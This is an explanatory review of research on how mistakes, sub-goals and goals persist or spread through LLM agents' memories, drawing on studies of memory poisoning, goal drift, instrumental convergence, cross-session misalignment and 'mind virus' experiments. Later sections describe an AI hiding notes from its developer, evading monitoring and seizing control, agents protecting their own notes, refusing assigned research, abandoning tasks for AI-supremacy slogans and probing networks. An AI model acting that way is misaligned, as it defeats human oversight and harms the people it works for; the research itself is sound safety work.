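Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that ran on the language model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identified attacks on a network from its traffic. After each task, an agent could store the task and what it had done. For each new task, the software put the one to four most similar stored cases in the agent's context as examples.

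The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. The team calls this "experience-following". It helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may then store its new output as an example for later tasks.

The team compared four policies for adding cases to the same starting memory of 100 or 180 cases:

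| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing, though the difference was tiny for network attacks. The health-records agent got only 13% of its answers right and stored nearly all of about 2,400 answers, so it added roughly 2,000 wrong cases to the 100 cases it began with. It produced so many wrong cases that they came to dominate its memory without needing any advantage in being copied.

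To measure how much the copied mistakes mattered, Xiong and colleagues ran a second version of the driving agent that retrieved the same cases, but with the correct path in place of the agent's own. When the original agent stored everything, its results fell further and further behind this corrected version. When it stored only good cases, it caught up after about 2,000 tasks. In another test, the team added random errors to the starting cases and let the agent store nothing new. Its success still dropped quickly within 500 tasks, so stored mistakes can do harm even when they can't spread to new cases.

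The team also tried deleting cases that had been poor examples. Once the agent had retrieved a case about five times, the software averaged the results of the tasks that used it and deleted the case if the average was too low. With accurate grades, this raised the success rates on the three kinds of task to 42.7%, 51.8% and 67.7%. When a language model did the grading, deleting cases lowered the success rate on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

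How closely an agent followed a case depended on how similar the tasks were. It would presumably have followed a correct case just as closely as a wrong one, and none of these results suggest that the agents copied wrong cases more readily.

### From a rule to a record and back to a rule

Many agents also draw general lessons from their cases. A trajectory is the stored record of what an agent did and observed in one task, and an abstraction is a rule, summary or skill that the agent infers from trajectories and stores. Wang and colleagues describe how a mistake could pass back and forth between the two.

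The coding agent's weekly review could produce this loop. Because the agent follows its cache rule, its trajectories show a rebuild before every test that passes. From that pattern, it could infer a new rule, "begin each test run with a clean cache". Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Unlike in ordinary re-use, the model can write the new rule without seeing the old one.

Deleting the old rule therefore doesn't remove the entries it influenced. The new rule is a separate entry with different wording. If someone deletes that too, the trajectories still show a rebuild before every success, and the agent can infer a third rule from them. The influence may not be permanent, though. Software that records which abstractions were in the context during each task could trace the influenced entries and delete them as well, and an old trajectory has no effect unless the agent retrieves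 it.

Wang and colleagues propose a memory design called Anti-Persistence, which stores trajectories and their outcomes but no abstractions. For each new task, the agent retrieves a few similar trajectories. It either reads them directly or first has the model write guidance based on them, such as a strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. After the task, the software discards the guidance. Bad guidance can still shape the new trajectory and so influence later guidance, but the agent can't retrieve the bad guidance later.

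### Exposure, production and admission

Wang and colleagues break the reproduction of errors into three probabilities. They "flag" an abstraction if tasks that used it turned out noticeably worse than tasks that didn't. Each time the agent writes a new abstraction:

chance of storing a flagged abstraction with a flagged ancestor = q × α × η

Here *q* is exposure, the chance that the agent is learning from at least one trajectory it produced with a flagged abstraction in its context. *α* is the chance that, given such exposure, the new abstraction is flagged too. *η* is the chance that the software then admits it to memory.

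If *q* is 0.5, *α* is 0.4 and *η* is 0.5, their product is 0.10. An agent that writes 20 abstractions in a round will then store an average of two flagged abstractions that have flagged ancestors.

Wang and colleagues warn that *α* "is not an offspring count, a causal effect, or a growth factor". An *α* of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that each bad rule produces 0.4 new ones, or that bad rules increase by 40% a round. The number of flagged abstractions will fall if the software also deletes three a round and no others arrive from elsewhere. And exposure makes no difference if the agent would have written a flagged rule 40% of the time without it.

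The formula does show where the process can be interrupted. Leaving exposed trajectories out of the lessons makes *q* zero, and rejecting every flagged abstraction makes *η* zero. Anti-Persistence admits no abstractions, which has the same effect on storage as an *η* of zero.

### What it costs to store the rules

Wang and colleagues tested their design on three sets of text-based tasks: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). They used three mid-sized open models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then attempted unseen tasks with its memory frozen. The average success rates over the nine combinations of model and task set were:

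| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Abstractions only | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and abstractions | 49.3% |
| Trajectories only | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with guidance discarded after use | 59.9% |

Agents with stored abstractions did better on average than agents without memory. But agents that kept trajectories did worse on average when they also kept abstractions.

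The lead of Anti-Persistence in this table has more than one possible cause, because its agents also learned from past results which kind of guidance to use. A more direct comparison kept the guidance and changed only what happened to it after the task:

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
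| Qwen, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm in these settings. On household chores, the Llama agent did slightly worse with stored guidance than the 29.3% it scored without any memory. But the comparison doesn't show that errors reproduced, because sound guidance written for heating an egg may still mislead an agent that has to clean a cup.

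Regular deletion didn't help much. AutoRefine, which gives skills higher scores partly for frequent use, did better than plain storage of abstractions in two of the nine settings, the same in one and worse in six. It also wrote and retrieved its skills differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deletion.

Wang and colleagues also gave the agent wrong rules on purpose. Another model, GPT-5.5, wrote matching pairs of rules, one correct and one incorrect, for 30 tasks that involve using apps. Qwen succeeded on 23% of the tasks without any rules, 40% with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones. The difference between 23% and 20% is about one task, so the incorrect rules did little measurable harm. The experiment didn't let the agent learn from these tasks, so it can't show whether the wrong rules would have led to more wrong rules.

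In a further test on shopping tasks, GPT-5.5 screened each new abstraction before the agent could store it. This raised the success rate of an agent that relied on abstractions from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers permanently added the screened abstractions to the Anti-Persistence agent, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The added set was frozen, so nothing derived from it could be added. If the result is reliable, stored abstractions can lower an agent's success rate by 12 percentage points even when no new ones are stored. Wang and colleagues give no estimate of the uncertainty in either test.

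### Rules with flagged ancestors

The most direct evidence on whether errors reproduce comes from Wang and colleagues, who traced which of an agent's stored abstractions descended from which. They flagged an abstraction if the agent had retrieved it in at least three test tasks and the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower in those tasks than in the rest. They then checked whether abstractions with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves.

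In most of the six settings examined, they were. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on household chores, where storing guidance also did the most damage.

Differences in task difficulty could produce this pattern even if every rule were correct. Suppose an agent succeeds at 20% of chores that involve heating something and 60% of other chores. The software mostly retrieves rules about heating for heating chores, so these rules will appear to lower success, and the audit will flag them. The trajectories that the agent produces with these rules are also about heating, so it will infer more rules about heating from them, and the audit will flag those for the same reason.

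The flags are also noisy. With three retrievals, an abstraction's success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so one unlucky task can decide whether it is flagged. The group without flagged ancestors may include abstractions whose ancestors the agent retrieved too rarely for the audit to classify. Wang and colleagues don't report how many abstractions were in each group, so the 55-point gap might depend on only a few. They also say they haven't rechecked the totals against the detailed logs. The audit doesn't compare the content of the rules, so a flagged descendant might contain a different mistake from its ancestor's.

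### Earlier notes that spoil later ones

An experiment in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* comes closer to showing cause, because it changed what the model could see while it wrote. GPT-5.4 worked through a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. It updated its notes after every puzzle. The puzzles and their order stayed the same, while the researchers varied how the model could update the notes:

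| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original trajectories and writes no notes | 76.6% |

The second and fourth versions differ only in whether the model could see its earlier notes while writing new ones. Hiding them raised accuracy by 20 points, so the earlier notes must have been making the later ones worse. Error reproduction requires this kind of influence, although here it passes directly from note to note rather than through behaviour. The result doesn't show that the later notes repeated the earlier notes' mistakes. The model may instead have left out useful details because an older note seemed to cover them.

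Repeatedly updating notes can lower a model's accuracy even when it learns from correct solutions. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. When it updated its notes one puzzle at a time, its accuracy on those same puzzles fell to 53% by the tenth round. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%. In a repeat with 33 puzzles, the model averaged 58.5% accuracy without notes and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

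The researchers found that the model sometimes merged lessons from different kinds of task in its notes, and sometimes dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In a shopping test, one stored procedure made the agent more likely to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and the agent's success rate rose when the researchers removed that procedure.

More capable models than those Wang and colleagues tested also declined. The researchers gave four of them full control over their own notes, which they could inspect, revise and delete. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, reached 80% at its best and ended at 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and then to 48%. Part of the fall from a best score is luck, since researchers can identify the best score only afterwards. But GPT-5.5 also ended ten points below its score without notes. The notes still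 left some models better off, including Sonnet 5, which ended eight points above its score without them.

### How long a single mistake lasts

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after one mistake enters a conversation. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each between a simulated user and an assistant with a memory, about topics such as the user's preferences, plans and routines. At the third turn, they gave the assistant either a correct answer or a nearly identical one containing an error. They then ran four versions of each conversation, in which the error could reach the assistant's memory, the user's next question, both or neither.

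The assistants ran on two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. One turn after the error, it appeared in replies more often than in conversations without the error, by 58 percentage points for one model and 64 for the other. Eleven turns later, the differences were 4 and 7 points. On average, the effect in each turn was about four-fifths of the effect in the previous turn. If the error had sustained itself, the effect would have stayed constant, or grown if the error was spreading.

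After the error had disappeared from ordinary replies, the researchers could often still get the wrong answer by asking about the fact directly. Errors that entered through the memory lasted longer than those that entered only through the user's next question.

Whether the error lasted also depended on the kind of memory. It gradually faded from a memory that the model rewrote after every turn, but it stayed in one that stored each exchange as a separate entry. Rewriting can lose good details, but it can also lose mistakes, which is an advantage that the puzzle experiments didn't show.

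Xiao and colleagues tried to undo the error's effect three turns after it occurred. Restoring the correct memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, restoring the conversation removed 27.5%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. Correcting the memory alone was not enough because the error was still in the conversation. The study included only conversations in which the error had entered the memory, so it shows how long such errors last but not how often they occur.

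An error can also last after the agent has observed the correct information. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined a small agent that rewrote a short summary of its situation after every step, using the previous summary and what it had just observed. One summary placed the agent in a bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. It corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot.

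The false claim survived several more updates, even though the agent repeatedly observed an empty pot. It then became vague and disappeared, without the agent ever writing that the pot was empty. The location error came back after the agent had corrected it. Choi and colleagues selected this case after looking at the results, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how common they are. They also found that some kinds of extra training improved the agent's task scores, but they didn't measure whether the training made false claims fade sooner. A memory that forgets everything would also contain fewer errors, as they point out, so a useful measure would also have to count how many true claims survive.

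### Looking for tea in Pokémon

A longer-lasting case comes from a project in which Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue. The paper *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of the model read the same context, criticised the agent's play and tried to point out false beliefs.

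At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea. Pokémon Blue has no tea, but the agent became convinced that it needed some and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

This mistake probably came from what the model had learned about the remakes in training, so deleting it from the notes might not have been enough. In a second run, the developer told the model to play like a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. The agent then avoided several mistakes of this kind, though the instruction may also have kept it from using helpful knowledge.

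Comanici and colleagues describe a worse form of the problem, "context poisoning", in which false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summaries. The poisoning can take a very long time to undo. In one example, the agent hoped that walking into a house and out again would make a guard move. An agent that corrects a false statement in one place can pick it up again from another, much as the assistants did when researchers repaired only the memory.

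The second copy of the model did not reliably solve this, and Comanici and colleagues name it as one source of the agent's fixations. It read the same poisoned context, which may explain why it made some of the same mistakes. The researchers describe episodes they observed in the game but don't count them, so it isn't clear how much longer false beliefs lasted than true ones.

### Persistence or self-propagation?

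Most of these mistakes persisted without causing their own spread. The health-records agent kept producing new wrong answers, the summary still contained an old claim about a pot, and the game-playing agent probably drew its belief about tea from training. A true idea could have lasted for the same reasons in each case. The search for tea may also have lasted partly because an agent can't complete the goal of finding something that doesn't exist.

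Error reproduction would be self-propagation in the strict sense, because the rule changes the agent's behaviour and the changed behaviour leads to another copy of the rule. The experiments support parts of this loop, showing that agents follow their stored examples and that earlier notes affect the quality of later ones. But no one has traced a particular mistake from a stored rule, through the agent's behaviour, to a new rule that contains the same mistake. The harm from storing rules could therefore come mainly from rules that persist and get applied to the wrong tasks.

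The loop would reproduce correct rules too, because any rule the agent already obeys has an advantage. A wrong rule would therefore mostly have an advantage over better rules that the agent hasn't tried. If a rule makes tasks fail, the agent may learn from the failures to avoid it. But if a rule wastes three minutes and then lets the test pass, the task still counts as a success. An agent that learns mainly from its successes should therefore be more likely to reproduce mistakes that waste time than mistakes that make tasks fail.

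## Can a sub-goal outlive the purpose it served?

An agent can also waste time or money on a sub-goal that it was right to adopt. Suppose a user asks the coding agent for a new payment page. The agent needs a test server to try the page out, so it adopts the sub-goal of keeping one running, at $20 a day. After the page goes live, nobody needs the server, but the agent may keep paying for it.

An AI might keep a server running after the task that required it has ended because its notes record the sub-goal but not the reason for it. It might also continue simply because it has kept the server running for so long. Or it might find that the next few tasks also call for a server.

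### A plan without its reason

When a long task fills the context, the software has the model replace the earlier part with a summary, which developers call compaction. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) measured how much this disrupts an agent's work. It took records of tasks that agents had completed, compacted the context partway through, and had twelve leading models finish from there. The best, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 68.5% of the time, and the average was 56.7%. Some of the failures might have happened without compaction too, since an agent doesn't always repeat a success, but the summaries probably left out things the models needed.

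When a model writes a summary, it leaves out what seems irrelevant at the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work for long periods, warns that compaction can silently erase a safety constraint the agent received at the start. A model summarizing to help with the task has no reason to include a rule that hasn't come up yet.

The reason for a sub-goal is at similar risk of being lost, because the agent can keep working as long as it knows that the server must stay up, even if it has forgotten why. Losing the reason does more lasting damage than losing the sub-goal. An agent that forgets the sub-goal can work it out again from the reason, but without the reason it can't tell when to stop. Adding the six words "until the payment page is live" to the note would prevent this.

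A sub-goal that lasts in this way is not self-propagating, because nothing about it caused the reason to disappear. Any other instruction in the same summary could have lost its reason too.

### Means that become ends

The sociologist Robert Merton described a human version of this problem in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy. Officials follow rules as a means to their organisation's purpose, and over time they come to treat following the rules as the purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence the rules required.

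As an agent works, its context fills up with examples of what it has been doing. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether this could keep an agent pursuing a sub-goal that no longer served its purpose. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Each agent managed investments for an invented firm. Its goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it had instructions to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, buy low-emission shares and sell the high-emission ones. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase, up to 64 trading quarters, and scored each agent on the ten quarters that followed.

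One score measured what the agent bought. If it put 80% of its money into low-emission shares in an ordinary run but only 60% after a profit phase, it scored 0.2 for drift. The other score measured the high-emission shares it should have sold but still held at the end.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, though by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never received a drift score above zero in 240 runs, and it kept few of the shares it should have sold. In general the agents were better at choosing new shares than at selling old ones, so the sub-goal's results outlasted its influence on new decisions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right shares but kept more of the wrong ones after longer profit phases.

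To find the cause, Arike and colleagues first tested whether the model was losing track of its original instructions, which a long profit phase pushes further back in the context. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models for the most part drifted much less, so distance alone could not explain the result. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had done with random strings. An agent that imitated this record would produce nonsense instead of trades. The more random strings the record contained, the more the agents drifted, and the models most prone to drift in the main experiment tended to be the most affected. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence for imitation suggestive.

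If they are right, each quarter of profit-seeking adds an example to the context and makes another such quarter more likely. This is self-propagation in the strict sense, but it reinforces whatever the agent has been doing, even producing nonsense. It can also keep an agent working towards its original goal. In a separate test, the agents had one goal from the start while news articles and emails urged them to drop it. When the instructions stated the goal forcefully, the agents hardly drifted, perhaps because they kept imitating their own early decisions. With plainer instructions, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit.

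### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of outside pressure with newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted in 30 quarters. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the model continue managing the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the assigned goal.

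In another version, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 quarters and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini handled the first phase and ten quarters of the second before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others treated profit as the goal when spending new money, but didn't sell the low-emission shares they had inherited.

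The drift score can make this look worse than it is. It depends on the shares of the budget that match the current goal and conflict with it:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (matching share − conflicting share)

If 80% of the budget is in old low-emission shares and the agent puts the other 20% into profitable ones, its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.8. An agent that had completely abandoned its goal would score 1. Menon and colleagues count the unsold shares as drift because the instructions told the agent to use its whole budget, including shares it already held. Without that instruction in the pressure test, GPT-5 mini no longer recovered fully from the inherited record. Some of what looks like a persistent goal may therefore come from unclear instructions.

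The team also tested whether models would stick to their own past behaviour after their instructions changed. They had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited its original instructions to say that the goal was low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting was much better at switching to the new goal, as were the OpenAI and Google models. The models received no message announcing the change, so a model that noticed the conflict had to choose between its instructions and 15 quarters of its own behaviour.

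Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients at the front of a queue while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B drifted noticeably after taking over from a GPT-4o mini that had drifted under this pressure. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. All the models in both studies are older than today's best, and Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare later models.

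Training could turn a means into an end more permanently, because it changes the model itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an AI that pursues reward in training only as a means to some other aim. If the AI never has to act on that aim, the aim could fade until the AI pursues reward for its own sake. The post offers this as one of several considerations and reports no case of it.

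### Sub-goals that serve almost any goal

An agent that shuts down its server after one task may want another server for the next. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would arrive at some of the same sub-goals. A machine built only to play chess would have reasons to acquire computing power, which would help it win, and to stop people from switching it off, which would keep it from playing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". His list of sub-goals that are useful for most goals also includes keeping one's present goals and improving one's abilities.

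A sub-goal of this kind can recur without memory. If someone deleted every note that mentions servers, the agent would still decide that it needed one as soon as a task called for it. This would look like attraction, but the cause may be the tasks rather than the model's habits of thought.

If the sub-goal helps with each task, its usefulness explains why the agent re-uses it, and the agent is planning well. A spare server might take an hour a week to maintain and save three hours in any week when a task needs it. If 80% of weeks bring such a task, keeping the server saves an average of 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 hours a week. If only 20% do, keeping it wastes an average of 0.4 hours a week. An agent that keeps a spare server in both situations has generalised too far, and the re-use in the second situation is a propagation advantage. This might come from training on text in which people advise one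 another to keep something in reserve. Researchers could look for it by giving an agent tasks that end before any reserve could be useful and checking whether it still builds one.

A sub-goal of self-preservation can help keep itself in the agent's memory, unlike a sub-goal such as getting more disk space. If the agent decides to protect its notes from deletion, it also protects the note that records this decision. The agent may have had a good reason at the time, such as a long project that depended on the notes. But the protection will remain after the project ends unless the agent remembers why it added the protection.

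### Long-term goals and shared memory

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an organisation that works on reducing risks from AI, applied similar reasoning to goals in 2025. An agent with a goal for the distant future will make more progress towards it if later sessions share it, so the agent has a reason to pass the goal on, perhaps by recording it in a memory they will read. An agent that cares only about finishing its current task has no such reason. Long-term goals could therefore become common even if they seldom arise.

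In Mallen's main example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does something small and immediate, such as replacing filler text in the data that AI systems process with something more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a prominent note meant to make later sessions care more about AI welfare. It hides the note in a memory that people can't read, because it expects the developer to object to the cost. After many sessions, the concern could become strong enough for the AI to try to take power from the developer, for instance by secretly corrupting the data that will train future models. Mallen adds that the AI's motives might be justifiable.

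Whether such a concern spreads depends on how many later sessions each holder converts:

converts per holder = chance of writing a note × sessions that read it × chance that a reader adopts the goal

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in 1,000 develops the concern unprompted. Sessions with the concern write a note 10% of the time, and 50 later sessions read each note. If 10% of readers adopt the concern, each session that has it passes it to an average of 0.5 later sessions, which pass it to 0.25 more, and so on. The total levels off at about two sessions in 1,000. If 30% of readers adopt it, each session passes it to an average of 1.5 others, and the concern keeps spreading until few sessions are left to adopt it or someone intervenes. The preference for pleasant filler gives the AI no reason to write a note, so it stays at one session in 1,000 even if readers would be just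 as likely to adopt it.

This would be self-propagation in the strict sense, since the goal causes the notes and the notes cause later sessions to adopt the goal. The process favours goals that extend beyond the current session, and Mallen is concerned that many of these are dangerous. It doesn't favour harmful goals over good ones, though. An agent that wants its users' records to stay accurate for years also has a reason to leave notes about that goal.

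Mallen also explains why testing before release might miss the problem. After six months of use, a memory is the result of many edits, each of which depended on earlier ones. A developer could invent a memory of the same size for a test, but may be unable to reproduce the process that determined which notes survived. Mallen proposes several safeguards, such as having a copy of the AI that lacks the shared memory monitor the original's work.

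### Memories that change what a goal means

A goal's effect can also change without anyone trying to pass the goal on. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, imagines an AI whose values are to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. The AI concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and it stores this conclusion. It will now apply its values very differently, even though their wording hasn't changed. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals.

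Herd expects that an AI's values might become more consistent as it reflects on its conclusions, and eventually stabilize, which he calls "value crystallization". This could be good or bad, and he thinks the values an AI ends up with may depend on the path it took. He offers little evidence from existing systems. He mentions reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but says he had not looked into them deeply, and he calls for experiments.

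A stored conclusion may also be correct, so a change in values alone is not a sign of self-propagation. But the same process could give an old sub-goal a new justification. If the coding agent concludes that "the payment page" includes every future revision of the page, the test server will always be necessary.

### Is selection weaker after training?

A commenter on Mallen's post doubted that memory would favour dangerous goals. Reinforcement learning changes the model, whereas notes change only the text a fixed model reads. If training has not produced an AI that seeks power, the commenter argued, the weaker selection among notes is very unlikely to do so. Notes whose benefits take longer to appear also go through fewer rounds of selection. In six months, a memory that the agent judges by each day's work goes through about 180 rounds, while one that it judges by the outcome of a six-month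 project goes through one. The commenter therefore expected careless work and gaming a score, both of which already appear in training, to spread through memory first.

Mallen replied that a dangerous goal could arise from an unusually ambitious task or from the AI's own reflection, and then last because the AI acts to preserve it. No long contest among notes would be needed. Mallen also thought that AI systems would have more reason to think ahead once they are in use, because their work remains and later sessions can continue or undo it. Almost nothing an AI does in training matters after the exercise ends, except through its effect on the model. Mallen expected future systems to keep learning while they work, which would bring back much of the selection that notes alone lack.

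The commenter accepted that long-term thinking comes more naturally when a model is in use, but still thought notes were unlikely to turn a well-behaved model into a dangerous one. Another participant pointed out that many memories would develop at the same time. If each of 1,000 separate memories had a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a dangerous goal, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%.

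The commenter is more convincing than Mallen about today's agents, because the bad notes researchers have found in them are mostly careless generalisations. Mallen's reply would be stronger for a system whose developer keeps retraining it on its own work.

### Grok and "MechaHitler"

In Redwood Research's follow-up the next year, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Mallen described ambitious long-term goals as "sticky". Mallen thinks spread between sessions is the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in the near future, though still quite unlikely with current systems. A rare goal that appears only in real use would not have to get past most of the tests developers run before release.

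As a precedent, Mallen cites Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For a short time in July 2025, Grok often called itself "MechaHitler". Mallen interprets this as a trait that arose by chance and then spread through what the chatbot read online. xAI blamed a code change that made Grok prone to repeating users' posts, including extremist ones. Both accounts could be partly right, since a chatbot that repeats what it reads will also repeat posts about its own behaviour.

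The episode is good evidence that what a chatbot reads after release can quickly change its conduct. It is much weaker evidence for Mallen's main argument, in which an AI passes on a goal because doing so serves the goal, because nothing suggests that Grok used the name to make later replies use it. A researcher with access to the logs could at least check whether Grok was more likely to use the name after reading its own earlier posts than after reading similar posts by users.

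### Anthropic's assessment

Mallen reviewed five companies' published safety documents for recent models and found that only Anthropic's, for Claude Mythos Preview, discussed misalignment spreading while a model is in use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rates the overall risk from the model as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic argues that ideas are unlikely to spread between sessions unnoticed, because sessions communicate through text, such as code and internal messages, and either software or employees monitor these channels. If a large amount of unusual information reached hundreds of sessions over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. A first attempt to pass on a complex plan would also probably fail to spread far, and would leave evidence. Anthropic accepts that a model might write messages that people can't interpret,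 or find an unmonitored channel, but considers this unlikely for Mythos Preview.

Mallen largely agreed with the assessment but criticised how little it affected the rest of the document, whose later sections on overall risk never refer to it. Anthropic's case also relies partly on the model's limited skill at long-term planning, which Mallen expects to improve soon. Anthropic had seen no such spread with earlier models, but Mallen thinks this offers limited reassurance about more capable ones.

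Monitoring is most useful against messages that look strange. An employee might well be alarmed by a secret plan, but would not be alarmed by an instruction to keep a test server running. Ordinary sub-goals that have outlived their purpose could therefore spread further than dangerous goals before anyone noticed, though each would do less harm.

A later case at Anthropic falls somewhere in between. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses the company's August 2026 report, which describes an experiment where Anthropic wanted Claude to find new kinds of data that make models misaligned. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones. The company discovered this only three days later, when someone read the agents' shared notebook. One agent had recorded its decision there, and later agents had done the same.

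The agents may have had a sound objection, and thezvi questions whether Anthropic should want a model that goes along with such a request. The notebook entry also may not have caused the later refusals, since all the agents ran on the same model and each might have had the same misgivings without reading about them. Anthropic could test this by repeating the experiment without that entry.

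## Can an idea get AI agents to pass it on to one another?

Anthropic's agents may have copied the refusal from their shared notebook, or each may have come up with it independently. An experimenter can rule out independent invention by giving one agent an idea that the others would be very unlikely to think of, then checking how far it spreads. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *Mind Viruses*. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads the AI agents that adopt it to pass it on to other agents.

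This matters for a single reasoner because what counts as one AI may be many agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 copies of Claude writing one program over nearly 2,000 sessions without anyone actively directing them. A lone agent that forgets everything between sessions is in a similar position. The default instructions for OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents, tell the agent that it wakes up fresh each session and that its files are its memory. It then has to decide whether to trust notes from an earlier session, much as it would with a message from a stranger.

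Earlier researchers had shown that harmful text can spread between agents when the software stores and re-sends it word for word. Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted to know whether an idea could spread by persuasion, with each agent choosing to adopt it and pass it on.

### A team of six

In the first set of experiments, six agents shared a coding project. Five had ordinary instructions and took tasks from a queue. The sixth could only send messages, and its instructions gave it a belief and a drive to spread that belief. The belief was either that whales deserve protection, that AI systems deserve moral consideration, that AI should rule over humans, or that one particular country should dominate the world.

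The researchers used another model, Kimi K2.5, to write the final instructions. It drafted many versions, the researchers tested them on small teams, and the model revised the ones that spread best. The experiments therefore show what an idea optimized to spread can do, but provide little evidence about how often such ideas arise by accident.

After 30 turns, the five agents learned that their context was about to be wiped, and each got a last chance to write in its memory file. A judge model scored each file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3. Retelling a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, the agent had to take up the cause, for example by proposing ways to protect whales. This is a demanding test of whether an agent adopted the belief, but it doesn't directly measure whether the agent passed it on. It also depends on the agent using its memory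 file. DeepSeek V3.2 never recorded the belief about AI welfare, and Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this mainly to limited ability.

The two benign beliefs spread in teams running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in teams running on Gemini 3 Flash. The harmful ones generally spread only in the Gemini teams. In tests on more models, the belief in AI supremacy also spread in teams running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not in teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

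In one Haiku team, the agents began designing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. In one Gemini team, agents abandoned their tasks for AI supremacy, filled the project with slogans and wrote scripts to keep the slogans there. Infected agents often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who hadn't joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare, and agents went as far as probing the surrounding computer network in only one trial in 20.

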